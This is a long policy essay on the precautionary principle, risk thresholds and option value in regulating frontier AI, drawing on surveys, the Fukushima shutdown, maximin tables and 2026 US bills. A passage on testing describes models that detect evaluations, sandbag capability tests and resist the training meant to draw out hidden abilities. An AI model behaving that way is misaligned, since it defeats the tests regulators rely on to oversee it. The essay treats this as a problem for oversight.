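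Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But the 22 people in the follow-up debate had weeks to study each other's arguments, and their views barely converged.

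A regulator cannot use these figures as the probability that a particular model will cause a disaster, because they cover all future AI over many decades and nobody can check them against a record of past cases. They do show that more than a small fringe is worried. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The Commission tells officials to consider even a minority scientific view if its holders are credible, so these figures are enough to justify research and compulsory testing. To hold back a particular model, officials should also have evidence about that model, such as the biology results in the example.

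### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar, makes the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. These versions forbid any step that might cause harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. Regulation can also cause harm, by depriving people of something useful or pushing them towards a more dangerous substitute. The principle therefore forbids the activity, regulating it, and doing nothing. Sunstein rejects it because "it leads in no direction at all".

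When a model is very good at finding software flaws, a strict reading of the Wingspread text counts against releasing it, withholding it and restricting access to it. If the developer releases it, criminals may use it to break into hospitals. If the developer withholds it, hospitals keep flaws that their own engineers could have found and repaired with its help. If only approved organisations get access, a small hospital left off the list may be worse off than before, because the model's existence encourages others to build one.

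Sunstein thinks that people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign and new technology is not. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect how likely those dangers are and what other effects a regulation might have. This explanation has some merit for AI, since the victim of a cyberattack knows about it, but a patient never hears of the drug that an AI model would have discovered if its development had not been restricted. However, the same habits can also make people too relaxed, because a catastrophe caused by AI is hard to imagine when none has ever happened.

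The objection does little to weaken the Rio version. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and that governments should not wait for certainty. He objects to rules that account for the risks of an activity but not the risks of stopping it.

### Deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors over about 14 months, a precaution that appears to have killed people. Its utilities burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but by much less in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and how those cuts affected deaths in very cold weather, when people need heating.

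They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. These cities hold only 28% of the population, so the national figure would be higher. The evacuation around the plant caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation killed almost nobody. By these estimates, the shutdown did more harm than the accident.

That comparison does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. Japan closed the other reactors to prevent another accident, so the 1,280 deaths should be compared with the deaths a second accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability. Most of the deaths from the first accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The study also attributes deaths to electricity prices while the government was urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that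 those campaigns increased deaths too, especially on very hot days. However, the 1,280 figure excludes deaths from the extra pollution.

The study is still good evidence that a precaution can cause deaths that few people notice at the time. Japan might have avoided many of the deaths by helping poorer households with their heating bills, or by restarting the safest reactors sooner. The Commission's rules on costs and regular review would have led officials to consider both.

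The lesson from Japan applies only partly to AI, because people there already depended on the electricity. Delaying a new model leaves users with the models they have, whereas switching off a model that hospitals and businesses already use is much more like closing a power station. This is a reason to act before release where possible.

### Consistency and proportionality

Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which he breaks down into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also counts against. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test.

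One version of the precautionary principle restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. It supports testing frontier models for dangerous biological capabilities before release, because a few months of testing is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself. An indefinite halt to AI development in one country is harder to justify. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. If that is a plausible route to catastrophe, the principle counts against the halt as well as against development. A halt by every leading country would avoid this problem if each could check that the others had stopped.

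Steel finds simpler replies to Sunstein inadequate. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed minimum. This excludes far-fetched scenarios, but the harms of the precaution may also meet the minimum, and then the contradiction returns. Another reply relies on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Since a government acts when it regulates, this view, if relevant, would count against regulation.

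Consistency depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, as a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. Steel calls climate change potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people, but he does not apply the word to a carbon tax that would cost the world 1% to 3.5% of its output. A halt to AI development could also be called a catastrophe if it delayed a cure for a disease that kills millions every year, and this version of the principle would then forbid both courses again.

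The review also accuses Steel of counting the same harm two or three times, because he wants precaution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the rule itself. An AI regulator could easily make this mistake by taking the most alarming reading of an ambiguous test result, adding a safety margin and then asking the developer to prove that the model is safe. Each step may be reasonable by itself, but together they could keep almost any model off the market.

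### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can be applied without probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option has outcomes worth 7 or 6, and another has outcomes worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second option is 99% certain to yield 15.

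The table applies the rule to a frontier model, with invented values for the benefit or harm to society.

| Choice | Model is safe | Tests would find a danger | Tests would miss a danger | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Test, and release if it passes | 90 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours never releasing the model, however unlikely the missed danger is. A regulator with reliable probabilities might choose differently. If the chances of the three cases were 97%, 2% and 1%, testing would be worth 77.3 on average, compared with 67 for releasing immediately and 0 for never releasing. If the chances were 88%, 2% and 10%, testing would lose 20.8 on average, and never releasing would be best.

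Maximin can also produce the paralysis that Sunstein describes. Suppose that, if this model is never released, a careless rival may take the lead and cause the same disaster. The worst outcome of never releasing is then also −1,000, and maximin gives no reason to prefer any of the three choices.

Gardiner, who borrows from John Rawls, would apply maximin only under four conditions. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, and the options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. The threat must be realistic, and people must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

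Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are unreliable, since figures of 0.1% and 20% both remained after eight weeks of debate. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains that people without precise probabilities may decide as though the true ones were unfavourable. It adds that people may also give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities, in which case better forecasts would not remove the case for caution. But fraud and ordinary cybercrime will produce enough incidents to estimate the risk, so maximin is inappropriate for them.

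An engineered pandemic or human extinction would be unacceptable. Based on the biology tests, a pandemic is a realistic threat, at least from models whose developers cannot rule out that they would help a novice cause one. Whether loss of control is a realistic threat is more debatable, because it depends on abilities that AI systems did not have in early 2026, though a regulator would need to prepare before systems acquired those abilities.

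The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. AI might bring new medicines, cheaper energy and higher incomes, which people care about a great deal, though estimates of their size vary widely. One response is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. This is plausible for extinction, which would also end the benefits. But the cautious option must also leave people with an acceptable minimum, and somebody with a fatal illness may not find a world without new treatments acceptable.

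Whether Gardiner's condition holds depends on how much a precaution gives up. In the table, testing a safe model results in a loss of 10, while never releasing it results in a loss of 100. Most people would care little about getting a somewhat better model a few months sooner, especially if they could keep using the old one. Almost nobody loses much if a model refuses to give detailed instructions for making a pathogen. The condition therefore holds for short delays and for limits on a few dangerous abilities, but not for a permanent ban on frontier development.

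Steel objects that Gardiner restricts the principle to easy cases, in which other decision rules would give the same answer. The table supports this objection. If tests found every danger, an ordinary calculation would favour testing once the chance of danger exceeded about 1%. Still, developers in a race may skip precautions that are obviously worthwhile for society, so it helps to know that cautious and less cautious people should agree on requiring them.

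Sunstein supports a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and concludes that the threat to human existence justifies regulation without conclusive evidence. That is a reasonable argument for regulation in general, but to choose between a testing rule and a ban, a government would still have to compare the harms each would prevent and the benefits each would give up.

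### Precaution for generative models

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary regulation suits older AI better than generative models, which produce text, images or code. Older "big data" systems find patterns in large datasets, for example to decide who gets a loan. A regulator can classify such a system by its use and require tests for known problems. The EU's AI Act largely follows this approach. AEI considers this approach poorly suited to generative models and would prefer rules for specific applications.

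*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a second AEI report, develops the argument. Howell distinguishes managing risk from managing uncertainty. She argues that generative models and the human systems in which people use them are complex and changeable, so nobody can know all the outcomes in advance. In her view, regulation cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and society will have to accept some harm while it learns.

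Howell is right that a regulator cannot list and test every use of a general-purpose model. But this is an objection to managing risk by predicting particular harms, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases where such predictions are unreliable. The Commission's version applies when scientists cannot fully evaluate a risk. If generative models are less predictable than loan-scoring systems, there is more reason for precaution with them, provided someone can identify a serious danger and a measure that would reduce it.

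Some measures guard against dangers nobody has predicted. A developer can release a model to a small group first, watch for problems, protect the weights from theft and keep the ability to switch the model off. *There is no core to precaution* makes a similar point about navigation, where people rely on various precautionary practices that no single decision rule captures. A ship's crew keeps a lookout and leaves a margin around rocks without predicting each collision.

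Rules for specific applications also miss dangers that arise before a model has any users, such as the Hugging Face breach. Learning from harm, as Howell recommends, is possible only if the harm is small enough to recover from.

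## Risk thresholds: how much danger is too much

Precautions rarely remove a danger completely, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Older industries often set a risk threshold, a stated combination of probability and severity above which an activity may not go ahead. This gives regulators a simple reason to stop an activity that exceeds the threshold until the operator makes it safer. For AI, it is hard both to justify a particular threshold and to tell whether a model exceeds it.

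### Limits for factories, reactors and airliners

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. Its 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. The activity must then change or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and the HSE does not usually require further precautions. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a £3 million barrier that prevents £2 million of harm, but ALARP would probably require it.

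These bands cover the risk to one person, so they can mislead when a single accident could kill many people. If an AI catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would be at the HSE's limit for the public, but the expected death toll would be about 800,000 a year. The HSE has a separate test for large industrial accidents, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000.

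British nuclear regulators use the same two figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant each year, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. American reactor operators must show that the yearly chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 for each reactor, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They add that Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers than on ALARP. The regulator examines each plant's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough.

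### What makes the numbers usable

Aircraft engineers calculate the risk of rare failures from the failure rates of individual parts, since nobody flies a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that fail independently, each once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Reactor engineers make similar calculations for pumps, valves and backup generators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes another version for medical devices, in which the US Food and Drug Administration combines the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it hurts a patient and the number of patients exposed.

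The hydraulic calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, 2.5 times the American target of one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, since four of the five reactors were not American and all were old designs, but nuclear regulators can at least check their estimates against a record.

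Frontier AI has almost no comparable failure data. No model has caused mass death, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate. A new model can do things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's record may not apply to it. Attackers, unlike worn machine parts, also change their methods when a defence works.

### Risk, capability and compute

Lawmakers and developers have proposed three kinds of threshold for AI. A risk threshold, like the limit for a reactor, caps the likelihood of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as helping an untrained person make a known pathogen, that triggers safeguards or a halt if a model has it. A compute threshold is an amount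 of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), that brings a model under a rule.

Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test for them. But the same hacking ability does more harm if criminals can get it and less if hospitals have already fixed their software. An estimate of risk includes these circumstances as well as capabilities, so it is in theory the best basis for a decision, but it is also the least reliable of the three measures in practice.

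For this reason Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. The developer or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and look for the ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and decisions about particular models depend mainly on tests for it. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk targets to decide which safety measures are adequate.

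Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance a year that somebody uses a model to start a deadly epidemic, and that 1,000 people a year would seriously try. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. If biologists think that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would raise that chance by 1 in a million, the added risk is ten times the limit. The developer would have to remove the ability or add safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. But if only 100 people a year would try, the same model is exactly at the limit without safeguards, and nobody knows which number is nearer the truth.

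A risk estimate with so much guesswork in it is a weak reason to block a particular release, and a developer eager to sell could choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues warn about this incentive but still want companies to set risk thresholds, partly because a company that has named its limit in advance finds it harder to accept whatever risk its new model turns out to carry. A capability threshold based on such estimates involves the same guesswork, but officials can at least argue about it once, before a finished product and its revenue are at stake.

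In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024 and scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but on average they were neutral on a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds the threshold (0.00). They only mildly favoured deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.54 to 0.56, depending on the wording), and participants from private companies were neutral. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea at all, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

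Raman and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by setting thresholds early, at the point where a model adds substantially to a danger but before the danger becomes severe. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to precise ones later. For models whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold roughly halfway to the ability of a human expert, because nobody can recall published weights and users can train the safeguards out. Some of their thresholds would ignore safeguards altogether because, they argue, people can bypass nearly all of them.

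Raman and colleagues also describe a stricter way to read test results. Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise in the share of novices who complete a dangerous task, and a trial finds a rise of 6 points, with a plausible range from 1 to 13. The measured rise is under the limit, but the top of the range is over it, so the developer would have to run a larger trial. They do not want every measurable rise to count as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason not to look for small ones.

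A threshold set early also catches some models that would have done no harm. These false alarms do fairly little damage if crossing the threshold only leads to better security and another round of tests, but if it leads to a ban, the developer and its customers lose a useful product with no gain in safety.

### One limit, many models

Even if every model meets a limit on its own risk, the total risk to the public can be large. Suppose the limit allows a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, every model is at that limit, and the models are independent. With *n* models, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. This is about 0.5% for 50 models and about 2% for 200. If the 200 models stayed in use for ten years, the chance would be about 18%.

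The American target for large radioactive releases allows far less total risk. The country has about 90 reactors, and the target limits each to a 1 in a million chance of such a release per year, which keeps the total below roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. To keep the total risk from 200 AI models equally low, a regulator would have to limit each one to 1 in 2 million a year.

Real models are not independent. Many learn from similar data by similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect dozens of them. If each model's risk stays the same, shared flaws lower the chance of any catastrophe in a given year but raise the chance of several together. Models can also be more dangerous in combination, for example if one plans an attack and another writes the code. Raman and colleagues warn that testing each model alone would then underestimate the risk.

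However, having more models to choose from does not increase the number of terrorists. If 1,000 would-be attackers would all pick the most useful of 200 models, the other 199 add very little danger, and multiplying by 200 exaggerates the risk. Multiplying makes more sense for accidents that begin with the model itself, such as an escape during a test, because each additional model adds another chance of an accident.

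A government could limit the total risk for the country and divide that amount among developers, but the first companies might use most of it and leave little for newcomers. Judging each model by its marginal risk does not keep the total down. Raman and colleagues point out that each release raises the baseline for the next, so many small increases could pass without anyone having approved the total.

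### Who sets the number, and whether benefits should move it

Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers have mostly done both themselves. Of the 98 statements in the Oxford survey, the experts disagreed most with the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They did not want governments to do it alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08). They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56).

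A panel is a sensible way to collect evidence, but it doesn't settle who makes the final decision. How many lives a country should risk for a useful technology is a political question, and a company's engineers have no special claim to answer it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Developers, however, have most of the evidence on the technical question of which abilities would bring a model up to the limit. A regulator could therefore set the limit, let developers propose the matching capability thresholds, and have independent scientists check the proposals.

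Limits in other industries already take benefits into account. The HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who are paid for their work, as for the public, and ALARP takes the cost of each precaution into account in the middle band. Raman and colleagues would also weigh benefits against substantial risks, but they think no benefit could justify intolerable ones. Their position is reasonable as long as whoever set the ceiling considered the benefits beforehand, because a ceiling that moved each time a developer promised a major benefit, such as a cure for cancer, would not limit risk.

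A benefit also can't justify a risk if we can get the benefit without taking the risk. A model can help chemists find new drugs without explaining to strangers how to spread a virus, so the drugs are no reason to allow those explanations. Benefit and risk are sometimes harder to separate, because the same knowledge of viruses can help both vaccine makers and terrorists. Even then, giving access to vetted laboratories may secure most of the benefit without raising the risk limit for everyone.

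### The triggers in American laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly named a harm without saying how likely it has to be. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The figure of 50 resembles the HSE's test for large accidents, but the HSE also gives a frequency, whereas "material" could mean 1% or 0.001%. The missing probability matters little in SB 53 because the law never forbids a release. It uses the figures only to determine which dangers a developer has to cover in its published plans.

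The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. None of the three states treats a model as dangerous merely because it exceeds the threshold, which fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues. In California, only developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

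The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, combines the same compute threshold with the same two figures for harm, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), counts fine-tuning and other later changes along with the original training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop a developer's work, by issuing emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The orders could cover development as well as deployment, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

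Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would create a narrower power, which could be used only when there is an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. On that description, a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon such as nerve gas would not be covered, however many people were in danger. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that an independent evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

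| Measure | What brings it into play | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety plan | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI act | Training above 10^26 operations | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
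| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict development or deployment | Before a House committee, with a revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent threat above the harm figures, from a listed cause | A federal judge may suspend the model at the Commerce Department's request | A draft in circulation |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case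 for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What "imminent" excludes

A model that, on everyone's best estimate, has a 1% chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 50 people would be 50 times over the 0.02% limit the HSE sets for a large industrial site. But a judge might well find that the model poses no imminent threat, because as far as anybody knows, no one is about to release a pathogen. A judge might find the same about a developer that stores a dangerous model's weights carelessly, or one whose training run will probably produce a dangerous model in six months. A series of cyberattacks would not qualify either if each did less than $1 billion of damage.

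The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so an official could claim that the risk is present as soon as the model exists, even if the harm may be years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" then adds nothing to "catastrophic risk", and courts are reluctant to interpret a statute in a way that makes one of its words redundant. Anthropic's draft, as the press describes it, leaves less room for the official's reading because the threat of harm itself has to be imminent.

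The Hugging Face breach falls below these triggers, since it killed nobody and no one has put the damage near $1 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, notes that the FRONTIER Act defines reportable incidents much more broadly than the risks that justify an emergency order. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident even if nobody is harmed, as does unauthorised access to its weights. Under the bill, officials would therefore learn of a similar breach but probably could not order the developer to stop.

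A good reason to keep an emergency power narrow is that a demanding trigger makes it harder to issue orders like the one that took Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, which rested on evidence that Anthropic said it had heard only verbally. But if the emergency power is narrow, the government also needs an ordinary power for dangers that are serious and not yet urgent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision would go some way towards this, since Broadband Breakfast reports that it would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

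### How developers' own thresholds worked in 2026

So far, developers' own decisions have held back more models than any statute has. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations. This gave some defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and no American law would have required it to hold the model back.

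OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a more formal scale, with a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

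The threshold made a difference in Astra's case during development, when most of the state rules have little effect. But OpenAI had reached the top of its own scale and still released the model within days, with safeguards it judged sufficient. That may well have been the right decision, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and chose the response. OpenAI could also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

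### Whether a test can show that a model is below the line

A model that designs a working cyberattack during a test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may not lack it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it too little time or left out a tool that a criminal would use. Raman and colleagues therefore want testers to use versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests, give them tools, and train them further on the dangerous subject. A small model that still cannot write a simple program is safely below a threshold for cyberattacks, but models closer to the threshold are harder to judge.

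Showing that a probability is low also takes many tests. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something disastrous on each occasion, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 30,000 trials. So if they run 30,000 trials without a disaster, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This is feasible for software because running 30,000 trials on a computer is far cheaper than flying 30,000 test flights. But the result applies to real use only if the trials resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both.

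Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the 30,000 clean trials all have that same cause, and another 30,000 would add no evidence that it is safe in real use. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear to be below a capability threshold that it has crossed. Raman and colleagues note that further training, the usual way to bring out a hidden ability, may fail on an advanced system that resists it.

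The tests can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks could show that the model was over a threshold of 8 hours, but not whether it was over one of 40 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they take people weeks to write and check, and the models improve in the meantime.

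In 2024, experts in the Oxford survey agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). Participants from private companies agreed less (0.67) than the others (1.46). They may know their models better or have more to lose if regulators distrust the tests.

One response is to treat a model as over the threshold unless tests can rule that out, as OpenAI did at first with Astra. That is a sound rule for severe dangers, but as tests become unable to rule those dangers out, it catches every new frontier model and no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Regulators would then have to rely more on the safeguards around a model. They can hire people to try to break through its filters or steal its weights. A failed attack does not prove that the safeguards are secure, but it is better evidence than a test that depends on the model's cooperation.

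## Steps that cannot be undone and the value of learning first

Tests often leave it unclear whether a new model is too dangerous to release. If better evidence is on its way, a government may do well to wait, especially if it could not undo a wrong decision. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It can justify a delay even for someone who is not especially averse to risk or concerned with worst cases.

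### Why waiting can be worth more than it costs

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about developing natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached the same conclusion. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it with a two-period example, which applies equally well to a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights.

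Suppose publishing the model would bring society a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 90% chance that the model brings another 100 and a 10% chance that it causes a net loss of 300. Researchers will know which outcome to expect by the end of the first year.

| Decision | First year | Later years, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 60 | 60 |
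| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Letting the developer publish now is worth 70 on average. Waiting is worth 60 without the coming evidence and 90 with it, so an official who forgets about the evidence will let the developer publish when waiting is better. The difference of 30 is the option value. Because these figures are plain averages, an official does not have to be cautious by temperament to prefer waiting.

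Option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the first year's benefits were 40 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 100, more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the value of a step, and that one then compares this value with the step's costs as usual. They did not claim that people should avoid every irreversible step.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. A delay during which nobody runs tests does not meet the third condition. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. If a rule makes developers build expensive facilities that have no other use, they cannot get the money back even if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

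The results from 1974 cover all-or-nothing choices and projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. But the effect can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after the harm to learning became clear. The damage is proportional to the quality of the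 technology, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands.

At the start, nobody knows whether there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a random time, so each year without it makes people a little more confident that it will never come. This learning can be slow. If people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average, their estimate falls to 10% only after about 16 years without one.

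Each sector should switch only if the damage from a disaster there would be below a threshold, L. Acemoglu and Lensman's equation for the threshold is:

(L − α) / (ρ − gₙ) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gₒ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L | The highest yearly damage, per unit of the new technology's quality, at which a sector should still switch | To be calculated |
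| α | A sector's yearly output per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| q | The quality gap between the technologies; e^(−q) is the old one's quality divided by the new one's | e^(−q) = 0.833 |
| ρ | The discount rate, at which society values later output less than present output | 5% |
| gₒ | The old technology's yearly growth | 2% |
| gₙ | The new technology's yearly growth | 4% |
| μ | The current belief that there will be a disaster | 0.2 |
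| λ | The yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 0.05 |
| η | The chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |

With these values, a sector that switches produces 1 a year instead of 0.833, a gain of 0.167. Each year there is a 0.5% chance (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. Switching is therefore worth the risk if the loss would be no more than about 33.4 (0.167 / 0.005).

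A sector that cannot switch back loses the future output of the old technology, worth 0.833 / 0.03 today, or about 27.8. That leaves room for another 5.6 of loss from damage in excess of what the new technology produces. This excess grows by 4% a year and society discounts it by 5%, so its value today is 100 times the first-year amount. The excess can therefore be at most about 0.056 in the first year, which makes L about 1.06. A sector should switch only if the yearly damage from a disaster there would be less than 1.06 times its output.

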